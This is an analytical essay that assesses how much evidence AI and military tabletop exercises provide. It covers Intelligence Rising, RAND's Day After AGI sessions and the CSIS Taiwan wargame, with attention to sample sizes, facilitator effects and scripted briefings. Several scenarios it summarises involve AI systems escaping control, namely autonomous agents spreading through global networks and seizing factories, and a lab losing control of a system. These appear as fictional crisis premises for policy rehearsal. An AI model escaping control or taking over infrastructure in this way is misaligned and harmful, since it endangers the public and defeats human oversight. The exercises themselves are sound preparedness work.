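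In one online game that Gruetzemacher facilitated, China started with five points of cyber power to America's four and secretly added more from the first turn. The US team negotiated a treaty that stopped most research on AI capabilities, although companies that no player controlled continued theirs. When China came close to winning on cyber power, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet breaking the treaty to research cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and worked openly on human-level decision-making. Its player had wanted to do this in secret but misunderstood the rule for secret research. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and a newly elected American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. The Chinese team ended up dominant, and its AI turned out to be safe. The player's confusion about the rule contributed a good deal to this ending, and another group with the same scenario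 might well have read the rule correctly.

### Seventeen forms and an online whiteboard

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after every game, and they did so for 17 of the 43. On the form, facilitators describe what happened in the early, middle, late and final stages, and rank how strongly eleven themes were present, including treaties, military threats and espionage. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

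Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run a game, gave each facilitator the forms from their own sessions. Each facilitator then wrote down (1) what decision-makers should know about AI over the next ten years, (2) which storylines, strategies and behaviours recurred, and (3) how running the game had changed their own views. Afterwards, Saeri led an online whiteboard session in which the three facilitators grouped their notes and named the groups.

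Writing the answers separately was a sensible precaution, because people who hear a colleague's answer first tend to move towards it. Its effect was limited, since the three had been sharing lessons from their games for years. For the 26 games without a form, the study relies mostly on memory, and a facilitator is more likely to remember a nuclear exchange than a game in which little went wrong.

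Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report their findings without numbers, saying that events happen in "most games", "quite a few games" or "a large minority of games". They could have used the eleven rankings to give a rough count for 17 of the games, but publish no tally of the rankings.

### What kept happening

The facilitators agreed on twelve clusters of recurring events, most of which describe a race that gets harder to control as it goes on. Companies lobby governments about AI safety, then cut corners near the end. Governments back their own country's companies, and states end up racing each other through those companies. In quite a few games the trailing side attacks to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few games someone uses nuclear weapons. According to the facilitators, military conflict never improved an ending.

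Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole the weights of AI models or the secrets behind them, often late in the game, and the victims frequently lost a lead they had built over hours of play.

Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, was a frequent source of conflict. In around a third of the more recent games, computing power was the main motive for China's moves against the island, and China invaded to seize the chip factories. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made everyone less trusting.

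Some games ended well, and the facilitators associate these endings with teams that recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed agreements with strong verification. Pausing before anyone reached the last level of the tree also helped, though the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. Even in these games, a dice roll usually determined whether the final system was safe.

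### Players or rules?

For most patterns, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game mechanic, which helps separate what the players did from what was built into the rules. The table gives five patterns with their mechanics.

| Pattern | How often, according to the facilitators | Mechanic listed beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race to advance their technology when research is public | Almost always | Research capacity and research progress |
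| Slow policy lowers global stability | Nearly always | The global stability score |
| Teams break agreements to slow down or cooperate | Common, in the few games that had an agreement | An optional "defection check" |
| Full nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West | No frequency given | None |
| Governments team up with their own country's companies | No frequency given | The choice of teams |

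The rules push companies to race. A team has to assign all its researchers every turn, so it can't simply stop, although it can move them to safety work or products. Research also makes later research easier. For example, one card gives the team that invents a general language model an extra point of talent, which helps with its next project. But the players contributed too. In the 2019 version, Avin and colleagues saw players chase ever more advanced AI in almost all games, even when earlier advances had proved risky. That version had no formal victory conditions yet, so the desire to win on points can't be the whole explanation, though the talent rules were already part of the game.

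Governments lag behind companies largely by design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause trouble for states unless governments act early. Global stability typically falls from seven to two or three by the fourth turn. Players in government roles made the lag worse because they struggled to think of inventive policies and were still working on disinformation when companies were close to the last level of the tree.

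In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a structured set of policies for governing advanced AI, and the study leaves out the games that used it. Comparing those games with the earlier ones would show how much of the government teams' lag came from a shortage of policy ideas. If teams given the tree still acted too late, the rules or the time pressure would be the more likely cause.

Treaty-breaking depends on the facilitator, who can secretly ask each party to a signed agreement whether it will comply or try to defect. Defection is easier if the signatories put little effort into verification. Usually at least one party defects, which can happen even if each one is likely to comply. If each of four signatories independently defects one time in five, the chance of at least one defection is 59%. The players choose to cheat, but the facilitator gives each of them a private opportunity to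 do so. The facilitators also saw only a few games with an agreement.

The facilitators' own rulings produced much of the pattern on nationalisation. They list no mechanic for it, but in their example, when the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator requires extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or lawsuits by the company. This may be a fair picture of American politics, but it made coordination harder for the US than for China, and the facilitators then observe that China is better at coordinating its companies.

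The alliances between governments and companies seem to have come from the players' own choices more than any other result did. The facilitator introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they spent most of their turns planning together at the same table. The design encouraged this a little by giving each government one company from its own country. A game with two Chinese companies would be a better test, since the government would have to choose between them.

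### The delay that nobody chose

In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the choice to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

Missing forms weaken this finding less than they would a claim about "most games", because a facilitator would probably remember an exception. The finding also runs against the leanings of the players, many of whom knew about AI safety and had spent the session talking about it. If people who worry about unsafe AI press the button when they play a chief executive, real chief executives under similar pressure might too.

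The scoring could explain a lot of this, however. Suppose a system is 60% likely to be safe now and another turn of safety work would raise that to 80%. A team that cares only about its own victory should wait only if a rival has less than a 25% chance of finishing first in the meantime. But if the team would be just as happy with a rival's safe AI, and the rival's system is also 60% likely to be safe, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. The victory conditions encourage teams to care only about their own victory, because they reward the team that builds the AI. A player on the US team in the online game saw too late that another team's victory is better than everyone losing, and wished the game let all the teams win together.

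The game's fixed ending also matters, because real companies have no final turn after which their actions stop having consequences. Several teams often reach the last level in that turn, when players want to know how the story ends after four hours of play.

It is also not entirely clear what counts as a delay. In the online game, the Chinese team spent years validating its system before fully deploying it. It had no serious rival left by then, so its choice hardly contradicts the finding that teams in a close race don't wait. But the example suggests limiting that finding to teams that fear being overtaken.

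The dice add a separate bias towards bad endings. When several teams deploy at once, each rolls for safety, and the story goes badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, two are both safe 64% of the time and three are all safe 51% of the time. These figures assume independent rolls. Real companies that drew on the same published safety research would tend to succeed or fail together, so having several developers would be less dangerous than it is in the game.

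### Who was playing

Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members worry about AI risk. Those games had 20 to 60 players, who had not met before. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people, from universities, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and training courses. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expertise in AI or its governance, or someone training for work in those fields.

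The players' expertise presumably made their moves more realistic, as the facilitators argue, but it also biased the games. At least one team championed AI safety in almost every game, and the facilitators suspect that this may reflect players' personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. In the online game, one player asked to play China so that he could outmanoeuvre the others, whom he expected to be kind people who wanted a happy ending.

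Players' professional backgrounds also affected what they focused on. People with technical training concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business thought more about governance or markets. If a client sends eight engineers, the game will probably be mostly about the technology tree and be recorded as a race between laboratories.

Most players came from the US and Europe, and many felt much more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that even confident portrayals may be inaccurate. This weakens the findings about China. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the US, and more predictable. After years of running these games, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of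 Western states. But Western players who know little about Chinese politics may fall back on their own priorities, which in these groups often included AI safety. The games therefore add little support for the facilitators' conclusion, even if it is right.

American politics caused similar trouble. Even US citizens struggled when an election made them switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Elections that moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican were usually very disruptive, partly because other states could no longer rely on American commitments. Dice rolls determined when power changed hands, but the players decided what the change meant. The facilitators take the wide variation in how people played Republican presidents as a sign of real uncertainty about how such presidents would act, but poor role-play would produce the same variation. In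 a March 2025 interview for Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher nonetheless said that the sensitivity of the race to changes of power was exactly what people were seeing at that moment.

The players also changed over the four years, and those in later games knew more about AI risk. In games played before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, early turns tended to be about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and catastrophic risks came up later. A lesson drawn from all 43 games therefore combines players from before and after chatbots became widely used.

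### How many games are 43 games?

Avin ran 12 of the 43 games alone, Gruetzemacher 11 and Fox 10, and they shared the other 10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three ruled differently on some matters, including nationalisations and the safety of the final AI.

Games run by the same facilitator resemble one another, and the correlated-runs formula adjusts for that. If the correlation r is 0.2, 43 games under three facilitators provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Nobody has measured r. The equivalent number would be about 26 if r were 0.05, and fewer than six if it were 0.5.

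The formula also assumes that the three facilitators are independent, but they designed the game together, sometimes ran it together, and passed on lessons that led to small changes in the rules. If they were treated as a single group, with r still at 0.2, the 43 games would be equivalent to fewer than five independent games.

The difference matters for the strongest finding, which concerns delay. If 43 independent games passed without a delay, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance of delay above about 7% per game. Twelve independent games would rule out only a chance above about 22%. It would still be fair to say that teams rarely delay under these rules, but "never" would be too strong.

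The facilitators could roughly estimate r from their own forms by checking whether theme rankings differ more between facilitators than within one facilitator's games, though seventeen forms are few for this. A difference between Gruetzemacher's games and the others might also come from the format, because Gruetzemacher led seven of the eight fully remote games and the facilitators found players more engaged and more creative in person. Assigning facilitators to groups at random would avoid this problem, as would having two facilitators rule separately on the same moves.

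### A technology tree that turned out less wrong than planned

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their median estimates. They wanted players to consider that it might be quicker than expected, and a short timeline also kept the world's politics familiar. By 2024, the facilitators found, to their chagrin, that the sped-up technology tree had been surprisingly close to events.

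This is one of the few places where part of the game is checked against outside evidence, and the game did well. But the check was informal. The designers judged the match afterwards, without a measure fixed in advance, and they judged a feature they had chosen for its effect on players. The result supports the technology tree but not the behaviour of the teams, which would need a separate check.

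Other parts of the model were less accurate. The game centres on large firms and treats start-ups as occasional shocks, but start-ups went on to lead much of AI development. The designers had tried other teams in the free-form years and found that actors had little effect on the outcome unless they did advanced AI research or had the power to govern it. That result depends partly on the game, because its rules reward AI research and its story ends when somebody completes it. A game about public opposition to AI might have given voters or trade unions more to do.

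### What the facilitators concede, and what came later

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that they push the story in particular directions, as designers and as facilitators, and that facilitators have recruited their successors through their professional networks. They note that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that the players were mostly young, educated and well-off. They also disclose that facilitators received a fixed fee for many of the paid games, though about half of all games were unpaid.

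They still think the lessons are worth having, for modest but reasonable reasons. They offer the lessons mainly to newcomers to AI risk and to people who have to plan for it. They argue that a few companies and two governments hold so much of the power over AI that a game with four teams can produce a plausible story. They also built the game mainly to teach, and a list of ways treaties fail is useful for teaching even if nobody knows how often each one happens. They would like other teams to build and run their own AI games so that people can compare the results.

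Evidence about the players has been slower to arrive. CSER promised publications based on surveys before and after the game. In October 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues referred to a forthcoming study by Mani and others, and the 2025 version of their article in the journal *Futures* still described the work on players as under way. Lara Mani helped to develop the online version of the game, so this study would also come from inside the project. It could show whether four hours of play change what people believe about AI, but not whether their new beliefs are true.

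The newer figures mostly concern the project's growth. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, reports in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) that there had been about 50 games by the spring of 2024. The charity recorded 19 games in its first 18 months and estimates that they had 152 participants, assuming eight per game. Brammer, Vora and colleagues, in *Science 2030*, put the total at more than 250 participants. They modelled a Google DeepMind game about AI in science on Intelligence Rising, and Avin helped to write it up.

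The increase in facilitators is the change that matters most for the evidence. Technology Strategy Roleplay reported at least eight, four of them still in training. With r at 0.2, eight facilitators raise the ceiling on the effective number of games from 15 to 40. The charity has also standardised its materials to make sessions more consistent. That should reduce the differences between facilitators, but any assumption in the shared materials will now be present in every game.

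## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: one crisis given to several groups

Every ending in Intelligence Rising depended on rulings, dice and elections as well as on the players. Researchers at RAND have removed most of that variation from their Day After AGI exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, although researchers disagree about the definition. The RAND researchers write a crisis in advance, give it to a group of officials and experts, and later give the same crisis to another group. Most groups act as the President's security advisers, talk for two hours and recommend a response. The sessions do not play out a future.

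RAND researcher Rich Girven wrote in October 2025 that his team had held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That averages 13 or 14 players per session and fewer than six sessions per scenario. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, the total is in the hundreds.

### A meeting with a scripted second half

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail. Between 10 and 16 people play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a security crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

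An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss their objectives and the options that their fictional staff has prepared. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reassess their first decisions. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technical weaknesses are much as they are today.

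The RAND team writes both turns beforehand, so a group that first recommended shutting down every robot in the country and a group that recommended waiting would get the same bad news in the second briefing. This makes the sessions easy to compare, since no adjudicator or dice roll can give two groups different scenarios. It also means the exercise can't show whether a recommendation would have worked.

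A notetaker at each session records the issues the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wanted. The notes also include capabilities that the discussion implied but nobody explicitly asked for. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes.

### Robot Insurgency: fifty players in four sessions

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

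RAND held four sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The mix of players changed a great deal:

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
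| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Three-quarters of the third group were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth came from government. A point raised by both groups is therefore better supported than one raised by two groups of analysts.

Smith and colleagues often report how many sessions a point came up in. These counts are less informative for topics that the briefing had already directed the players towards.

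| Topic | Sessions that raised it | Prompt in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who launched the attack | 4 of 4 | The culprit was unknown, and attribution was one of the questions for players |
| Shutting down vulnerable machines | 4 of 4 | The government was already considering a shutdown |
| Attacking the rogue AI | 4 of 4 | Players had to propose new actions |
| Working with China against the rogue AI | 4 of 4 | The threat was global, but the listed decisions did not mention China |
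| How the public would react | 2 of 4 | None listed |
| Whether ordinary communications could still be trusted | 1 of 4 | None listed |

We would expect any group to ask who launched the attack. The agreement about China is more informative because the players had to reach it themselves, although a worldwide threat points fairly strongly towards international cooperation.

The groups agreed that attribution was important but disagreed on how to respond. Players who blamed China wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Players who blamed terrorists wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The players saw that these policies were incompatible, so groups that all stressed attribution could still recommend responses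 as different as mobilisation and partnership. Smith and colleagues do not list what each group finally recommended.

Two groups discussed the public's role, and players in each disagreed about it. Some thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the matter, but both wanted a plan for public messaging.

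Only one of the four groups noticed that an AI spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised the phones and email that everyone else's plans relied on. There are probably other such points to find. If a quarter of groups would notice a given point, four groups in a row would still miss it 32% of the time.

### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

The first report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six sessions of a different crisis. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

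According to Girven, all six sessions raised the need for credible technical verification, ways to work with AI companies, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act quickly. Here too, much of the agreement comes from the scenario. Both turns rest on a technical claim that the players cannot check, so they are almost bound to want better ways of checking.

The disagreements were between individual players. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

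Much of this probably reflects what people believed when they arrived. If so, the balance of a group's recommendations depends on who accepted the invitation. RAND could check by asking every player to write down a recommendation before and after the discussion. Six sessions of the usual size would then provide 60 to 96 separate first opinions, and comparing each player's two answers would show what the discussion changed.

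More groups played Viral Uplift, a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. The players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Their policies depended on whether they thought AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them.

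### Three European cabinets

RAND Europe used the same method outside the United States, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers in each.

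In their crisis, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Its developer had public money and political backing. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards. It was "open-weight", meaning that anyone could download and run it, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated all three sessions, though their list has seven entries:

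- when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis
- how to act against a company that the state has championed
- how to manage risk when the government can't evaluate the model itself
- how to prevent misuse of open-weight models
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to improve institutions
- whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely

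The champion and the open-weight model come directly from the scenario. The first item is better evidence because it describes how the officials behaved as well as what they asked for. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what kind of event they were facing instead of responding to it. Advisers can ask officials to endorse thresholds in any meeting, but they need an exercise to see officials lose time without them.

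With only one session per country, nobody could tell a national difference from a difference between two groups of people. If the French officials had been keener than the Germans to protect the company, the reason might have been French industrial policy or simply who attended. Agreement across the three countries doesn't have this problem, and it is somewhat reassuring that the officials who agreed worked for different governments.

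### What four out of four supports

The most favourable assumption is that each group is an independent random draw from all the groups that might have played. Under that assumption, if four groups out of four raise an issue, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such groups that would raise it runs from about 40% to 100%. Because the interval extends below half, this result doesn't support saying that "most" groups would raise the issue. Six out of six just about does, since the lower end of its interval is 54%.

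The difference between "all sessions" and "two sessions" in the Robot Insurgency exercise could also easily be luck. Suppose three-quarters of all groups would discuss China and three-quarters would discuss the public. Across four sessions, each topic would have a 32% chance of coming up in all four and a 21% chance of coming up in exactly two.

Picking out the unanimous topics after the sessions makes this problem worse. Smith and colleagues list 19 issues, capabilities and playbooks. If each had a 75% chance of coming up in any session, about six would come up in all four by chance, and a reader would naturally take those six as the consensus.

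### Why the sessions are not independent

Giving all four groups the same briefing does no harm if the claim is that most groups of this kind, *given this briefing*, would want a back channel to China. But policymakers want to know what officials would need in *any* crisis of this type. For that purpose, the four sessions test only one of the many briefings RAND could have written, and its quirks affect all four results.

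The formula for correlated runs gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when sessions share a briefing. The table below assumes a correlation of 0.2 between such sessions, though nobody has measured the true figure.

| Unanimous result | Lower 95% bound if sessions are independent | Equivalent number of independent sessions at 0.2 | Lower bound at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% | 2.1 | 18% |
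| 4 of 4 | 40% | 2.5 | 23% |
| 6 of 6 | 54% | 3.0 | 29% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 3.6 | 36% |

At that correlation, repeated sessions with one briefing can't give more information than five independent sessions would, however many are run. Adding a second briefing on the same kind of crisis, preferably written by another team, would give more information than running ten more sessions with the first.

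The staff-written options also narrow the discussion, because players given a list tend to argue about what is on it. In the Robot Insurgency series, the RAND team made small changes to the scenario and options between sessions, drawing on earlier sessions to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible in an exploratory exercise, but it means later groups worked from options that earlier groups had helped shape, so some of the later agreement may reflect the earlier groups' influence.

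RAND first invited officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then extended the list to agencies that AGI might affect and to people recommended by invitees and its own experts. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. People chosen this way are likely to agree that the government needs more capacity to analyse AI, and 33 of the 50 Robot Insurgency players were analysts themselves. Officials with no interest in AI, who would also sit on a real Principals Committee, might have asked for something else.

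The method of recording also makes the sessions' results more alike. Observers looked for issues, capabilities and playbooks, so a group that thought existing plans were adequate would have left little for them to write down. The notes also covered what a discussion *implied*, so the same few analysts' judgement affected every session's results. Two analysts could code the same recordings separately, without knowing which topics the other sessions had raised, and RAND could publish how often they agreed.

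Players may also share assumptions about how disasters unfold. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), an essay on AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophe, describes a script that cyber policy has followed for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public panics. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups concentrated on preventing panic in the first turn. They may have been right to, but they could have agreed because they shared this script as easily as because they understood how the public behaves.

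### What RAND claims and what it disclaims

The researchers are fairly careful about their early results. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They put off judging which policies are best until they have trends from enough runs of a single scenario, though they don't say how many runs would be enough.

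Girven also claims, more ambitiously, that the sessions are a growing empirical base and that they reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. To support the second claim, which is causal, RAND would need a way to score decisions and would have to give some groups a faster-moving crisis than others.

The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), pools 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. If "nearly every" means 24 of 26, the 95% interval for the share of such games that would produce this warning is 75% to 99%, far narrower than four sessions could give. But the games were about an economic crisis caused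 by AI. The players accepted that premise and worked out what it would mean for workers, so 26 games are no better than one as evidence that mass displacement is coming.

Lawson makes a similar complaint about news coverage of such exercises, which treats the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. His example is a 1996 RAND Day After study in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective Iranian response. The 1996 team was not forecasting, and one miss is weak evidence about the method, but it does show that a scenario can seem important enough to rehearse and still get the main danger wrong. Lawson thinks contingency planning is worthwhile, and he mainly criticises companies that use scenarios to influence Congress.

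RAND's plans for the series would produce better evidence than more sessions of the same exercise. Smith and colleagues propose running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack, or in a country that has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing these groups' recommendations with those of the original groups would show whether the capability everyone asked for changes what players recommend. If groups that know the culprit still can't agree, tracing the attack was a smaller obstacle than the first four groups believed. RAND would need to assign players to the two versions at random, since the original groups differed so much in experience.

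### A single session in Washington

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a similar crisis given to a single group on 8 April 2025, at about the time the Robot Insurgency series began. The session was held alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium, and the account mentions no repeat. Players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. Later, they faced signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

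The institute concluded that current ways of handling a crisis might not work for AI threats that move fast and are hard to interpret. One participant said there was no plan or manual for any of these events. One session can show that a particular group didn't know of a plan, but asking the agencies would be a better way to find out whether the government has one than holding another exercise.

The Robot Insurgency players also said that the United States had no such plan. This adds a little support, since two organisations using different scenarios got the same answer. But both drew on the same policy community in the same season, so some players may have read the same papers or even attended both events.

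The institute's design had one advantage over RAND's in that some participants played foreign actors such as China. Everyone in RAND's four Robot Insurgency sessions played the American side. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, but nobody was assigned to decide whether Beijing would use it. RAND could pass each group's proposal to a second group playing the Chinese leadership and record its response, which would take another two hours and a dozen people who know Chinese politics well.

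## Two wargames repeated on purpose: a Taiwan invasion and a cyber-nuclear crisis

RAND's researchers hope eventually to compare different versions of a crisis. Two groups of security researchers have already done this with military games. A Washington think tank played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, changing its assumptions between runs. Researchers from Stanford's Hoover Institution and the US Naval War College gave a nuclear crisis to more than a hundred teams and varied only what each team knew about cyberattacks. Neither game is about AI, but both were run enough times to separate the effect of the design from the effect of who played.

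### A rulebook for an invasion

Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham built the wargame in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They asked whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would succeed, what would most affect the result, and what both sides would lose. Retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials played it, according to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*.

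A game took about a day. Each turn covered three and a half days of war, and most games lasted around six turns, or three weeks of fighting. Players moved aircraft squadrons, ships and submarines on a map of the Western Pacific, and battalions on a map of Taiwan. Each team had an "operations officer" from the project staff, who helped turn the players' intentions into moves.

Umpires settled nearly all the results by applying rules, and used their own judgement only when players did something plausible that the rules did not cover. The designers based some rules on past campaigns, such as using Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could land troops. They based other rules on the performance of individual weapons.

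The rule for a supersonic anti-ship missile shows how this works. The designers assumed that 85% of missiles launch properly. The target ships fire two interceptors at each missile, each with a 70% chance of stopping it, so 9% get past both. Of those, 90% steer correctly, and jamming and close-in defences stop 70% of those that do. Multiplying 0.85 × 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.3 gives about 2%, or half a hit from a salvo of 25 missiles. The designers then allowed for serious blunders by either side and converted the result into a table for a 20-sided die. A roll of one to six means no hits, and a 20 destroys the whole group of ships. With that allowance, the average hit rate in the standard rules is 7.4%.

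Because the designers published these steps, critics can dispute individual numbers. The designers thought their own interceptor figure was optimistic. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles (27%) hit, so the designers also tried a version in which a quarter of the missiles hit. In The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023), a speaker gives the project great credit for publishing its methods and assumptions as well as its results.

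Fixed rules make runs comparable, but some results that look like findings are built into the rules. Cancian and colleagues write that the invasion "always starts the same way", with a bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force. They worked out that bombardment in advance and applied it to every game to save time, so its appearance in all 24 games is not evidence that a real war would start that way.

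The project also relied on judgement to score each game at the end, usually with the war unfinished, and to decide what to change when players corrected the designers. These changes were small, and the designers say that the same rules applied from the first game to the last. For example, the team added US submarines in the Philippine Sea after several players with Pacific experience pointed out that the United States keeps submarines there continuously.

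### Twenty-four games out of 33 million

The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions, such as whether Japan would join the war. If each has just two possible values, there are about 33.5 million (2^25) combinations. The team played a base scenario, with every assumption set to its most likely value, three times. They changed one or more assumptions in the other 21 games.

| Scenario | Games | Outcomes | Average US combat aircraft lost |
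|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate trending against China | 270 |
| Pessimistic (changes that mostly favour China) | 17 to 19 | 3 Chinese defeats, 7 stalemates trending against China, 2 unclear, 3 trending towards China | 484 |
| Optimistic (changes that mostly favour the US side) | 2 | 2 Chinese defeats | 200 |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | Chinese victory | None (the US stays out) |
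| "Ragnarok" (Japan neutral, US bombers neutralised) | 1 | Chinese victory | Only aircraft on Guam or carriers |

The published counts for the pessimistic group are inconsistent. Cancian and colleagues give 19 games in one place and 18 in another, their overall total of 24 leaves 17 for this group, and the outcomes they list add up to 15. None of these games ended in a clear Chinese victory, so the main conclusion stands, but readers can't calculate the exact share of each outcome from the report.

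Every pessimistic game assumed that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile designed for land targets, could not hit ships. Most also assumed other disadvantages, such as late American entry or a slow Taiwanese response.

### What changed with the scenario and what changed with the players

The three base games are the best measure of between-run variance because they used identical assumptions. Their outcomes were fairly similar. China lost at least 90% of its amphibious fleet every time. In two games the invaders ran out of supplies within ten days without capturing a major city. In the third, they landed in the south, took the port of Tainan and lasted until about day 21.

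Losses varied much more. The United States lost 168 to 372 aircraft and 7 to 20 large surface warships besides carriers. In one of the three games, the Chinese team did not attack bases in Japan at all. The only American loss that never varied was two aircraft carriers, in good part because the scenario starts with two carriers in exposed positions near Okinawa.

American losses averaged 214 more aircraft in the pessimistic scenario than in the base scenario, but the three base games alone differed by as much as 204. Losses in the pessimistic games ranged from 90 to 774 aircraft, and the lowest was below that of any base game. A researcher who played each version once could therefore have concluded that the pessimistic assumptions reduced American losses.

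Cancian and colleagues attribute the range mainly to the American teams' strategy. Some teams rushed reinforcements to bases close to Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them on the ground, while others held back. The scenario seems to have had more influence than the players on who was winning, but less on the losses. A single game would therefore have been a fair guide to the winner but a poor one to the losses, though nobody could have known this without playing several.

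Even the winner sometimes depended on one player's choice of strategy. In one game, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the entire invasion fleet in a single turn. Cancian and colleagues write that anyone who saw only that game would have reached "a highly erroneous conclusion", because other Chinese strategies did much better.

Repeating the game also showed that Chinese teams usually landed in the south, where Taiwan's defences are thinner, though no rule required it. They did so in 21 of the 24 games. If the games had been independent, the 95% interval for the share of teams landing there would be 68% to 97%. But the games were not fully independent, because each team had an adviser from a staff that had seen earlier landings succeed or fail.

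### Twenty-five causes and 24 games

Cancian and colleagues also published a scorecard that rates how much each of 25 changed assumptions helps or hurts the invasion. Statistics alone could not produce these ratings, because 24 game results can't determine 25 separate effects plus a baseline, even if chance plays no part. Most of the games also changed several assumptions at once.

The cleanest comparison is between the three base games and three others that changed only one assumption, removing the JASSM-ER missile's anti-ship role. The base games produced two Chinese defeats and one stalemate trending against China. The other three produced one Chinese defeat and two such stalemates. The two sets differ by a single game, yet the wargame report concludes that losing the anti-ship role was especially difficult for the United States.

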